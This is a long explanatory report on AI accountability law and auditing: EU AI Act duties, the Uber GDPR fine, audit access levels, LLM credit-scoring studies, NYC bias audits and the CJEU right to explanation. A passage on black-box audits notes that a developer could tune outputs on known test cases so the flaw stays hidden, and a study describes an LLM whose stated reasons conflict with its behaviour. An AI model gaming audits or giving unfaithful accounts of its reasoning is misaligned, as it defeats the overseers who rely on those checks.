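The developer writes the technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keeps it for ten years. The people responsible must date and sign the test reports, so a regulator knows whom to question. The developer also gives the deployer instructions that state the system's accuracy and foreseeable risks. The deployer must follow them, put competent people in charge of oversight, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

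Annex IV of the EU AI Act requires an account of the system's general logic, and Article 13 requires enough transparency for a deployer to interpret the output. Neither requires a SHAP table or a written rationale for every verdict. Article 86 separately gives some affected people a right to an explanation.

Under Article 74, the market surveillance authority gets full access to the documentation and the data the developer used for training and testing. It can demand the source code only if it needs the code to judge compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. For a bank's credit evaluator, that authority is normally the financial supervisor. A company that gives an authority misleading information can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover.

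Almost nobody has to do this yet. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, and guides from the year before, such as *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (Scott, 2025), still give that date. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law amending the Act, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component of regulated products, such as lifts. A bank that puts its evaluator into service before the deadline may not have to comply until it significantly changes the design.

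### Assessing the effect on rights

In a fundamental rights impact assessment, a deployer states in writing, before first using a system, whom the system might harm and what the deployer will do about it. According to Scott, Article 27 requires one from public bodies, private companies that deliver public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or certain kinds of insurance. Ms Varga's bank would have to write one, but a private employer that uses AI to screen job applicants generally would not, even though its system is also high-risk.

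The assessment has to describe how and how often the bank will use the evaluator, which groups it is likely to affect, the specific harms they could face, how humans will oversee it, and what happens if the harms occur, including how people can complain. According to *Unlocking Ethical AI*, a note by the law firm Timelex, the bank then notifies the market surveillance authority of the results. It does not have to wait for approval.

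The Act does not set out how to judge whether a harm is serious. A European Commission note of May 2026 offers a method, and *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes it in detail. Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor, prepared the note for the Commission's research ethics team. He had already worked on a template in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024). The note advises scientists applying for EU research funding and carries a disclaimer that it is not official guidance, so it does not bind banks. But it describes its method as aligned with the Act, and its annex lists credit scoring among the uses that can affect consumers' rights.

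The method rates the risk to each right separately as low, medium, high or very high. The rating depends on how likely the harm is, how many people are exposed to it, how serious it is and how hard it is to reverse. The method doesn't use numerical scores or average the ratings across rights.

Averaging the ratings would make the ranking of products depend on arbitrary numbers, because the four labels give only an order, not how much worse "very high" is than "high". Suppose the bank rates its evaluator "very high" for discrimination and "low" for privacy, while a rival product is "high" for both. If the labels from low to very high count as 1, 2, 3 and 4, the bank's evaluator averages 2.5 and the rival 3, so the rival looks worse. If they count as 1, 2, 4 and 8, the averages are 4.5 and 4, so the bank's evaluator looks worse.

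Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, any limit on a right must be necessary and proportionate in itself, so excellent data security does not justify refusing people because of their surnames. The note also criticises the data protection impact assessments that companies already carry out under privacy law. In theory these cover all rights, but in practice they frame everything in terms of data protection, which "largely obscures the rationale" for other rights.

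Without a single score, a supervisor with 200 assessments to review has a harder time deciding where to start. It could sort them by their worst rating, which at least keeps a "very high" from being lost in an overall score. The method still combines likelihood, reach, gravity and reversibility into one label, but this is easier to defend because all four describe the same harm. A bigger weakness is that the bank chooses the labels for its own system, so the supervisor needs the evidence behind a "low" before it can rely on one.

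### The Uber fine

While the AI Act's duties are pending, enforcement has come mainly under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, which has applied since 2018. Article 5 of the GDPR makes organisations responsible for showing that they comply. Article 58 allows a data protection authority to order a company to hand over any information the authority needs for its work, and to obtain access to premises and equipment. Trade secrets are a weaker defence against an authority than against a customer. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that a company relying on a trade secret must put the claim before the competent authority or court.

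In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber €824,990,000, the second-largest fine under the GDPR so far. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* is the official summary. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software automatically suspended drivers it suspected of fraud or whose customer reviews were too low, and permanently deactivated some whose reviews stayed low. Complaints from 171 French drivers led to the investigation, which the Dutch authority handled because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

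Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions about a person that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The authority therefore had to establish that there was a decision, that it seriously affected the driver, and that no person was meaningfully involved. It also found that Uber had breached Article 13 by not telling drivers enough about the automated decisions. Article 22 allows exceptions, for example when an automated decision is necessary for a contract. Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations* (2026) notes that the authority's announcement does not mention whether Uber relied on one.

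Human involvement was harder to establish than the effect on drivers, since a driver with a blocked account cannot earn. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French data protection authority CNIL, refers to "the complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". CNIL worked with the Dutch authority on the checks and the analysis of the evidence, but neither its statement nor the European summary describes that evidence. In August, neither the regulator nor Uber had published the full decision, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*. The most useful evidence would presumably be records of how long passed between a flag and a suspension, and whether anyone at Uber opened the driver's file in between.

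Uber is appealing the fine. According to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company told Reuters that its policies include human review and a chance to dispute suspensions, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, with 126 in Europe deactivated over low ratings in 2021.

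Uber's answer that a suspension was brief is relevant to how badly it hurt the driver, but it does not show that a person made the decision. The figure of 126 is relevant to the size of the fine, but it leaves out everyone suspended for suspected fraud. Uber's denial that software alone permanently deactivated drivers is the most important answer, because it directly contradicts a finding of fact. Because the denial covers every case, one reliable record of such a deactivation would disprove it. An explanation sent to that driver, listing the poor ratings, would not, because it could read the same whether or not a manager had looked at the file.

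None of the published findings depends on how the software calculated the risk of fraud, or on whether it was right about the detours. The authority needed an account of Uber's procedure, which a method such as SHAP could not have provided. If Uber had assigned someone to review each suspension before it took effect, the authority would have faced the harder question of whether the reviewer actually made the decision.

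PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) notes that a November 2025 European Commission proposal would turn Article 22 of the GDPR into a set of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. Regulators would then need less proof that no human was involved and more evidence about how the system decides and whether its safeguards work.

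The case also shows how slowly this kind of accountability works. The complaint, which the CNIL received in 2020, had already led to a €10 million fine in 2023 for informing drivers badly. In its decision letter, *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (2023), the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens objected, among other things, that Uber gave drivers its guidance notes only in English. Uber is still contesting that fine too. Fines do not go to the drivers, but a Swiss digital-rights group that helped them request their data is preparing a class action for compensation.

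### When someone else holds the records

Uber could at least look for the answers in its own systems, but a bank that rents an LLM often cannot. Piernot argues in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation that has to explain a decision often lacks the evidence to do so. A decision may depend on a model from one company, software from another, data from a third, and the bank's own rules. Companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs but omit the model version, the instructions, any documents the system looked up, and the thresholds that turned an output into a decision.

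Suppose a bank rejects Ms Varga's application in March, its supplier replaces the model in June, and in September the supervisor asks whether her surname affected the result. To answer, the bank would have to rerun her application with a different surname on the March version of the model. Testing the new version would not show how the old one treated her surname. If the March version no longer exists, the bank could still be unable to answer, even if it kept her application, the verdict and the rationale.

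The AI Act partly closes this gap. A bank that builds its own credit evaluator on a rented LLM becomes the "provider" of a high-risk system and takes on the developer's duties, including documenting a system whose main component it did not make. Article 25 therefore requires the supplier of a component to agree in writing to provide the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Developers of general-purpose models must also document their models' capabilities and limits for companies that build on them. If a supplier handles personal data on the bank's behalf, the GDPR requires a contract that entitles the bank to the information it needs to demonstrate compliance.

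Article 12 requires logs that help to identify risks and monitor the system, but it lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. For credit, the bank and its suppliers have to work out what a useful log contains. The bank can record most of this itself: the exact text it submitted, its instructions, the settings, the raw output, the cut-off, and the name of whoever approved the result. It needs the supplier to provide a fixed model version, notice of changes, and access to retired versions for as long as customers can complain. The Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short to cover that period, though financial law may require a bank to keep them longer.

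A large bank can probably negotiate such terms. A small lender may have to accept the supplier's standard contract, in which case it should consider whether to use the model for credit at all. The lender could avoid much of the problem by running an open model on its own machines, because it could keep a copy of the model.

Courts can also shift the duty to explain toward the party that holds the evidence. In its 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, the Court of Justice held that a bureau's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The bureau, which knows how it calculated the score, then has duties under Article 22. The same reasoning probably would not apply to an LLM's developer, because SCHUFA scored individuals, whereas the developer supplies a general model and the bank specifies whom to assess and by what criteria.

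### Compliance on paper

Much of this evidence consists of documents that companies write about themselves, and a company can describe oversight that nobody carries out. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed developers, deployers and experts for a 2025 report and found that many people working with high-risk AI do not know how to assess or reduce risks to rights systematically. If so, some assessments will be poor even when the companies are honest. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, calls the temptation to reduce these assessments to a checklist "strong and inherently dangerous".

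The penalties are also uneven. The Act's list of fines covers deployers' general duties under Article 26 but omits the rights assessment required by Article 27, so the penalty for skipping that assessment depends on national law. Authorities also may not read what they receive. PPC Land cites figures showing that the Dutch authority imposed fines in 0.03% of its cases from 2018 to 2023, and in July 2026 the European Data Protection Board warned that the volume of complaints was straining regulators' resources.

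A written commitment gives a regulator something to check, although the objection is right that documents alone don't prove what a company did. Uber's statement that its policies include human review, for example, doesn't establish what happened to a driver's account in 2019. But suppose the bank's documentation promises that a loan officer examines every refusal, and the logs show one officer confirming 400 refusals in an afternoon. The supervisor needs both records to see the discrepancy. It can then ask the executive who signed the documentation to explain it, and can fine the bank if the answer is false. Because commitments can be checked in this way, a company has some incentive to promise little, so the law has to specify what the documents cover.

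The value of the paperwork therefore depends largely on whether somebody compares it with the records. The Spanish consumer federation CECU (2025) wants well-resourced authorities that can review rights assessments and act on them, and assessments that can lead a deployer to halt a project. It also wants the results made public and affected people involved from the start. The Act requires little of a private lender on either of these last two points. The lender has to notify the authority but does not have to publish its assessment. Timelex says the law encourages consultation with affected groups, and mentions this for the public sector. The bank could therefore complete its assessment without talking to anyone it had refused, and send the supervisor a careful document that omits postponed payments.

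## What auditors need from an explanation

The supervisor could send an auditor to compare the bank's document with what the evaluator does. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes AI audits as structured evaluations of how well a system meets specific requirements. The auditor needs a requirement to test against, for example that an applicant's surname makes no difference to the result, and evidence chosen by someone other than the bank. The bank's own explanation does not count as such evidence, because to an auditor it is a claim that may be false.

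An auditor can test a claim only if it rules something out. If recent arrears and a short time in the job were the real reasons for refusing Ms Varga, changing them in her file should make approval more likely. The auditor should change both together as well as one at a time, because either might have been enough on its own for a refusal. An auditor cannot use a letter that says the bank refused her "after a full assessment of your circumstances", because no prediction follows from it.

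### What each kind of access allows

Query access, or black-box access, means the auditor can submit files to the evaluator and see the output. That is enough to swap surnames, measure error rates on past borrowers, and test a rationale's predictions. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least this much, because queries give concrete evidence about the particular system being audited. It adds that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, but this is true only if the auditor gets the same model version, instructions and settings as the applicants did, which the auditor cannot establish from queries alone.

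Queries can also miss rare faults. If changing the surname alters one verdict in 200, an auditor who tests 100 files has a 61% chance of seeing no change. Casper and colleagues point out that there are too many possible inputs to test, so the result depends on which ones the auditor thinks of. A developer who knows the tests in advance can adjust the outputs on those cases and leave the flaw in place. The auditor also can't tell which part of a system produced an effect. If the bank runs a fraud filter before the evaluator, a surname might have its effect in the filter.

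With the logs and the bank's instructions, the auditor can rerun a random sample of real refusals and check whether the wording the bank gave the model matches its published policy. Casper and colleagues call information about how people built and deployed a system "outside-the-box" access. It includes code, training data and internal test results, and it can expose large errors in the data. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) checked an earlier collection of human rights judgments that researchers had used to train and test models. Of 3,549 training cases labelled as having no violation, only 652 belonged in that category. Most of the others were cases that the court had not accepted for a decision on the merits. An auditor who could only query a model would have measured its accuracy against those labels without knowing they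 were wrong.

White-box access gives an auditor the model's weights and the values it computes while processing a file. The auditor can use these to search for failures much more efficiently than by guessing inputs, to trace which internal features influence a verdict, or to train the model further and see whether harmful abilities emerge. A bank that rents its model doesn't have this access, so it cannot grant it. The developer could let the auditor run any analysis on the developer's machines without copying the weights, which Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access.

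Even full access to the model might not reveal the error in Ms Varga's file, because the evaluator used the entry of two missed payments as it received it. The auditor would have to find out how the bank fills in that entry, or compare the entry with her previous lender's records.

### An audit of three LLMs as credit evaluators

In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) compared how LLMs used loan files to make predictions with the explanations the LLMs generated. They used LendingClub data, as Geng and colleagues did, but their LLMs made the predictions instead of explaining another model's.

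The data covered about 396,000 loans from 2007 to 2016, each marked as repaid or defaulted. The researchers removed details such as addresses and job titles, which left 21 inputs. They trained LightGBM, a program that combines many decision trees, on 80% of the loans and kept the rest for testing. The LLMs were Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, small open models from 2024. The researchers gave each LLM a prompt with a loan's details but no examples, and asked for the probability of full repayment with a brief explanation.

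The main measure of accuracy was the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen repaid loan a higher probability of repayment than a randomly chosen defaulted one. Random guessing would score 0.50. LightGBM scored 0.73, and the LLMs Gemma, Llama and Qwen scored 0.67, 0.65 and 0.61. Averaging Gemma's predictions with LightGBM's did not help, as the combination scored 0.70.

The researchers then computed SHAP values for all four models on 250 loans. SHAP requires only the ability to query a model, but it uses many queries. Even with a version of the method that reduces the number of queries, each loan took about 440 calls to the model, or 110,000 calls for each LLM. The table shows how far some of the inputs moved the predicted probability of repayment on average, in percentage points.

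| Input | LightGBM | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-grade (A1 to G5) | 6.2 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 0.4 |
| Grade (A to G) | 1.3 | 7.9 | 6.5 | 2.5 |
| Annual income | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| Length of loan | 2.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Interest rate | 2.2 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 0.5 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 0.6 |

LightGBM relied on the sub-grade and the LLMs more on the grade. This is the most striking difference, but it may be the least important, because a sub-grade such as B3 includes the grade B, so the models were using much the same information. The LLMs also hardly used the length of the loan, which is more likely to be a real fault because the length was useful to the most accurate model.

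A higher interest rate also had opposite effects in the models, raising the predicted chance of repayment in LightGBM and lowering it in all three LLMs. Lenders charge risky borrowers more, so the LLMs' direction matches common sense, but LightGBM predicted better. Perhaps the interest rate overlaps so much with the sub-grade that its remaining effect reverses once a model has accounted for the sub-grade. An auditor would mark the LLMs wrong if the standard were LightGBM, and LightGBM wrong if it were common sense, even though explanations of two models can both be accurate when the models rely on different inputs.

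A conflict between an LLM's own account and its SHAP values is more serious. AlMarri and colleagues asked each LLM whether a given input would affect an application positively, negatively or not at all, and treated the answers as "unverified rationales". All three answered that a higher debt-to-income ratio counts against the borrower. For Gemma, however, the SHAP values at high ratios were positive, so heavy debts seemed to raise its estimate.

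Gemma's answer and its SHAP values cannot both describe its behaviour correctly, but the conflict does not show which is wrong. The SHAP values are estimates, based here on comparisons with five typical loans and on four random orders of the inputs. SHAP also mixes values from different loans, so some estimates may rely on Gemma's output for an impossible loan, such as one with grade A and sub-grade G5. To settle the question, an auditor could take a few hundred real files, raise the debt-to-income ratio and any figures that depend on it, leave everything else unchanged, and see which way Gemma's estimates move.

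The evidence against the LLMs' explanations is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, the explanations "often fail to align" with SHAP, but the detailed comparison covers only two inputs, the debt-to-income ratio and the sub-grade. With three LLMs, that makes six comparisons, and only one, for Gemma, is a clear mismatch. The LLMs were also asked a general question that didn't refer to a particular loan. An LLM can answer such a question using general information about credit from its training data, so the test provides little evidence about the reasons an LLM gives for a particular refusal. For the same reason, the five matches are weak evidence that the explanations are faithful.

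### Asking experts, or another LLM, to judge the reasons

Some claims need an expert to test them. A lawyer can say whether the facts a model picked out would support its conclusion in law, which querying the model cannot show. Namazov and colleagues tried this kind of expert review with a classifier that predicts from the text of a case whether the European Court of Human Rights found a violation. The classifier was a fine-tuned version of LEGAL-BERT, an older kind of language model that outputs a label without written reasons, so the researchers used two methods, MaRC and ISR, to extract the passages its prediction depended on.

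In ten cases, one lawyer, Expert A, marked the passages that supported a violation. Another lawyer, Expert B, then read only the passages extracted by MaRC, ISR and Expert A, 30 documents in all. Expert B judged whether the passages in each document supported a violation and whether they were sufficient to establish it. ISR's passages failed on both counts in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's in seven. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based" or part of a date. Expert A had chosen fewer, longer passages that kept the order of events.

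Yet MaRC had done well on the automatic tests of faithfulness. One measures how much of its confidence the classifier keeps when it sees only the extracted text, from 0 for a blank page to 1 for the full text. MaRC scored 0.61, compared with 0.25 for random passages. If the classifier did use these passages, the auditor has learned of a serious flaw in it that a more readable explanation would have hidden. But another test, which retrained the classifier after removing the passages, ranked the methods differently, so the fault may lie partly with the extraction. Expert B's verdict shows that the passages are bad legal reasons, but it does not show whether the classifier relied on them.

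The study cost thousands of euros in lawyers' time for ten cases, so the researchers also tested whether LLMs could replace Expert B. They used Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and Gemma 2 27B, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Llama achieved the highest score, 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.71), on whether the passages were sufficient. Gemma scored −0.03 on the same question and −0.23 on whether the passages supported a violation. Most of the confidence intervals included zero, and the LLMs often disagreed about the same document. Namazov and colleagues conclude that such models are not yet reliable enough for this work.

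The result comes from only 30 documents, so it is as compatible with fairly good agreement for Llama as with almost none, and newer models might do better. Even so, an auditor should check an LLM against experts on the same kind of case before having it approve another model's reasons. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) separates checking whether ratings come out the same when repeated (reliability) from checking whether they measure what they are supposed to measure (validity). Human ratings need checking too. Four lawyers had to work through twelve practice cases before they could settle the instructions that Expert B followed.

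### Many explanations for one decision

So far the auditor has been testing an explanation without asking why the bank offered that one. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that the choice matters more than the test. They distinguish cooperative settings, where a developer looks for bugs and wants the most informative explanation, from adversarial ones, where a bank has refused a customer who may sue. In an adversarial setting the bank wants an explanation that nobody can contest. Their argument runs as follows:

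- A complicated model has no single true reason for a decision, only various ways of summarising its behaviour.
- Different methods, and different settings of one method, therefore give different explanations of the same decision, and nothing makes one of them correct.
- The party that runs the system chooses the method.
- So where interests conflict, it can choose the explanation that suits it, without saying anything false.

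The experiments support the second step. Four standard methods ranked the inputs quite differently for the same model and person. In a well-known German credit dataset with 20 inputs, each person had more than 100 counterfactual explanations. The choice of model adds to the variety. On a diabetes dataset, a simple formula and a collection of decision trees made the same prediction in 94% of cases, but their SHAP values could be quite different for a patient on whom they agreed.

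Ms Varga's case shows that the choice of comparison group can change which factor contributes most to a score. Compared with the bank's average applicant, her missed payments contributed most, 0.8 out of 1.7. But the bank could reasonably compare her with other applicants who have recent arrears. If they average 1.8 missed payments, spend 20% of their income on debts and have been in their jobs for six years, her missed payments contribute 0.1, her time in the job 0.5 and her debts 0.6. Both sets of figures are correct, but the second would lead her to think about her debts and not about the entry that the bank got wrong.

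Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, compare this kind of selection to p-hacking, in which a researcher tries many statistical analyses and reports the one that gives the desired result. They discuss explanations that tell people what to change, and think explanations should aim at understanding instead. A bank that sells debt consolidation loans, for example, would have a commercial reason to mention Ms Varga's debts. Companies can manipulate explanations deliberately, but the argument does not depend on bad faith. A compliance team that tries three methods and adopts the one with the fewest awkward results may see this as ordinary quality control.

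The first step of the argument is too strong. There may be no single answer to how much each input mattered, but the scoring model would have approved Ms Varga with one missed payment. Narrow questions like this, about what would happen if one thing changed, have definite answers to the extent that the system's outputs are stable. The ambiguity comes from condensing those answers into a short list of reasons, and from letting the bank decide how to condense them.

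An auditor can therefore select the cases at random, so that the bank cannot offer its best ones, and fix the explanation method and comparison group before seeing any results, so that the bank cannot pick the most favourable explanation. Bordt and colleagues go further, arguing that an auditor needs query access even to check whether an explanation relates to the system. They argue that an auditor with that access should ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly on data she chooses.

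That advice is right when the auditor already has a question in mind, such as whether the evaluator discriminates by surname. It is less convincing for an LLM evaluator that reads whole letters, because the auditor can't test everything and has to choose where to start. A thousand rationales might show frequent references to missing documents, which the auditor could then vary in tests. If the bank tells customers that job history decided their cases, but tests show that it rarely matters, that false statement is also an audit finding.

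### Using a model that anyone can check

The remaining reply is to avoid the problem by not using opaque models for important decisions. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for inherently interpretable models, which people can follow directly, rather than black boxes with explanations added afterwards. The three-input scoring model is interpretable in this sense, because an auditor given the weights and the cut-off can recompute every refusal with a calculator. The bank could still choose how to summarise Ms Varga's score, as the two comparison groups show, but the auditor would not depend on the summary.

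Bordt and colleagues expect that most of their criticism would not apply to interpretable models, but they knew of no research that had tested these models between parties with opposing interests. A bank using such a model would still have some discretion, because it chooses the inputs and the cut-off. A clear formula can still use someone's postcode as a stand-in for ethnicity, although an auditor would be able to see that postcode is an input.

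In the LendingClub study, the least transparent models were also the least accurate, which counts against the usual objection that interpretable models are less accurate. But the study cannot show how accurate a simple formula would have been. AlMarri and colleagues call LightGBM "transparent and interpretable", although their settings allowed it up to 10,000 trees. An auditor could ask the bank to fit the best short formula it can to the same loans, then justify any extra complexity by the extra accuracy.

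A formula also cannot process Ms Varga's letter. The bank could have an LLM extract facts from the file, such as the number of missed payments, the reason given and the documents supplied, and then apply a formula to those facts to reach a decision. The auditor could check the facts against the file and the decision against the formula. This would not work for judging whether a post is harmful, because nobody has a formula for that, and the rules that summarise LLM judges' decisions match those decisions least well on borderline cases. For judgments about harmful posts, the auditor has to rely on queries and logs.

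### What audit laws have delivered

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require companies to commission and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024). It covers automated tools for hiring and promotion. An independent auditor must examine each tool every year, and the employer must post a summary on its website. The audit reports how often people in each sex and ethnic group pass, but doesn't explain how the tool decides. Each group's pass rate is divided by the highest group's rate to give an "impact ratio". If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women pass, the ratio for women is 0.8. US agencies commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

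Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for these audits and found 116 up to November 2024, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies. The other companies may not have broken the law, because it applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion, and, as Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains, employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Outsiders therefore cannot tell an employer that ignores the law from one that it does not cover, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

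Just over half of the audits reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8. The ratios above 0.8 are not very reassuring either, because 83% of the audits were missing the sex or ethnicity of some applicants. Suppose that, in the example above, another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If they were all women who failed, the ratio for women would be 0.53, and if they were all women who passed, it would be 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues calculate that 70% of the reported ratios could really be below 0.8 under extreme assumptions like these, and 28% under the milder assumption that applicants with missing data resemble the others.

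The audits had other problems that access to the models' internals would not have fixed. The law allows auditors to pool data from several employers, so the audit on a company's website may include few or none of its own applicants. Where real data are scarce, auditors may use test data, and some had used scores from a random number generator. One auditor declared that tools "passed" even though it lacked demographic data for most of the applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

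In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, found the responsible city agency's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the agency found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations among the same companies. The city has promised to improve, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells the bias audits that the law requires and produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection.

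Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, is the first state law to require independent audits of the companies that develop the most advanced AI models (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The yearly audits start in January 2028. Under the bill as the state Senate passed it, they apply to developers with revenue above $500 million (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must describe the method and the information reviewed, and a lead auditor must sign the report. The developer then publishes the report with redactions.

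These rules deal with several of New York's problems, particularly the missing methods. They also give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents. According to Wilson Sonsini, the final law keeps this provision. But the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's requirements for a safety framework, which the developer writes itself, so a developer could pass by carefully following a modest framework. The Senate's text also does not specify whether the auditor may query the models or examine their weights.

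The framework covers catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build biological weapons, so an Illinois auditor would have no reason to examine how a bank uses the developer's model to assess loans. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* adds that only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, and that it gives individuals no right to sue.

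## What the affected person is owed

Ms Varga wants to know why the bank refused her in particular, what information about her it used, and whether the decision was right. She would not find the reason for her refusal in an audit report or a supervisor's file. An overall error rate of 5% answers none of her questions, because it does not show whether she is among the 5%.

Article 15 of the EU's GDPR entitles people to a copy of the data an organisation holds about them. For the solely automated decisions that Article 22 restricts, such as Uber's suspensions of drivers, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 allows such decisions where they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can give their own view, contest the decision, and demand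 that a human step in.

The GDPR mentions an explanation only in a recital, an introductory passage that is not binding by itself. Lawyers therefore disagreed for years about whether people had a right to an explanation, until a case about a phone contract settled the question.

### CK and the €10 phone contract

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2025), an Austrian mobile operator had refused to conclude or extend a €10-a-month contract with a woman identified as CK. The operator relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, which found her not creditworthy enough.

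CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company challenged the order, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more. It had already given her a score and stated that certain socio-demographic data had "equal weighting" in it. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled that this was not enough for her to understand how the company had forecast her behaviour.

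CK had won, but the company told her nothing new after the ruling. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, rejected her application on the ground that the company had already met its obligation. She went to court again, and the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to determine what the company had to disclose. The court also noticed that the information CK had received showed very good credit standing, whereas the profiling behind the refusal had rated her as unable to afford €10 a month. This was a more serious problem, because the company's account of its own assessment appeared to be false.

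The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the information must be extensive enough for the person to check that the decision was based on it. It reasoned that otherwise any company could supply incorrect information and the right would be useless.

### "Actually applied"

The Court of Justice held on 27 February 2025 that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because a layperson could not be expected to follow either. The complexity of a system does not excuse the company from explaining it. The Court reasoned that the right exists mainly to let people give their view of a decision and contest it, which they cannot do properly without understanding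 the reasons for it.

The words "actually applied" effectively make faithfulness a legal requirement. If equal weighting produced one score for CK but a different calculation produced the refusal, the company has to explain that calculation and why the results differed.

The judgment gives CK less help in checking the explanation. She can verify her data through the separate right to a copy, but the Court did not hold that she must receive enough information to verify the explanation itself. The explanation has to be true, yet she may have to rely on an authority or a court to find out whether it is.

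The Court also suggested that it could be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result. Telling Ms Varga that the scoring model would have approved her if her file had shown one missed payment would lead her to the incorrect entry, while an equally true statement about her debts would leave the error hidden.

The judgment does not specify which change a company must mention. For a model with three inputs, the bank could give Ms Varga one change for each: one missed payment, or debts of 24% of income, or five years in her job. Together with a copy of her data, which would list two missed payments, this would give her most of what she needs. A table of SHAP values alone would probably be inadequate, for much the same reason that a formula would be.

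### What the expert wanted and what the Court required

The expert in Vienna had listed the minimum information CK should receive. The Court of Justice's reasoning covers most of that list, though the Court did not go through it item by item.

| The expert's list | What follows from the judgment |
|---|---|
| The personal data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex | She must be able to understand which of her data the company used |
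| The mathematical formula | Not sufficient alone, and the company does not necessarily have to disclose it |
| The value she received for each factor | Not specifically required; it may be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result |
| The ranges of data that receive the same value | Not specifically required, for the same reason |
| Scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers | Other people's data go to an authority or court, which decides how much she may see |

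The expert's list would let an auditor recalculate the score and compare it with others. The Court's version is for a person deciding whether to object. Neither can replace the other. CK could have understood a clear explanation based on equal weighting, but only a check of the kind the expert proposed would have proved that explanation wrong.

The law has not yet fully settled how much detail a person can demand. The judgment requires the description to show which data the company used. The Court of Justice of the EU's press summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that people must understand how the company used the data, but the summary is unofficial and does not bind the Court. National courts will have to decide what is sufficient in each case.

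### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people the right of access to their data where access would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not permit such a rule, because a country cannot settle every conflict between access and secrecy in advance.

A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must instead give the information to the data protection authority or a court. That body weighs the company's interest against the affected person's and decides whether the person may see all of the information or only part. The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal other people's personal data. The company cannot refuse outright to provide the information.

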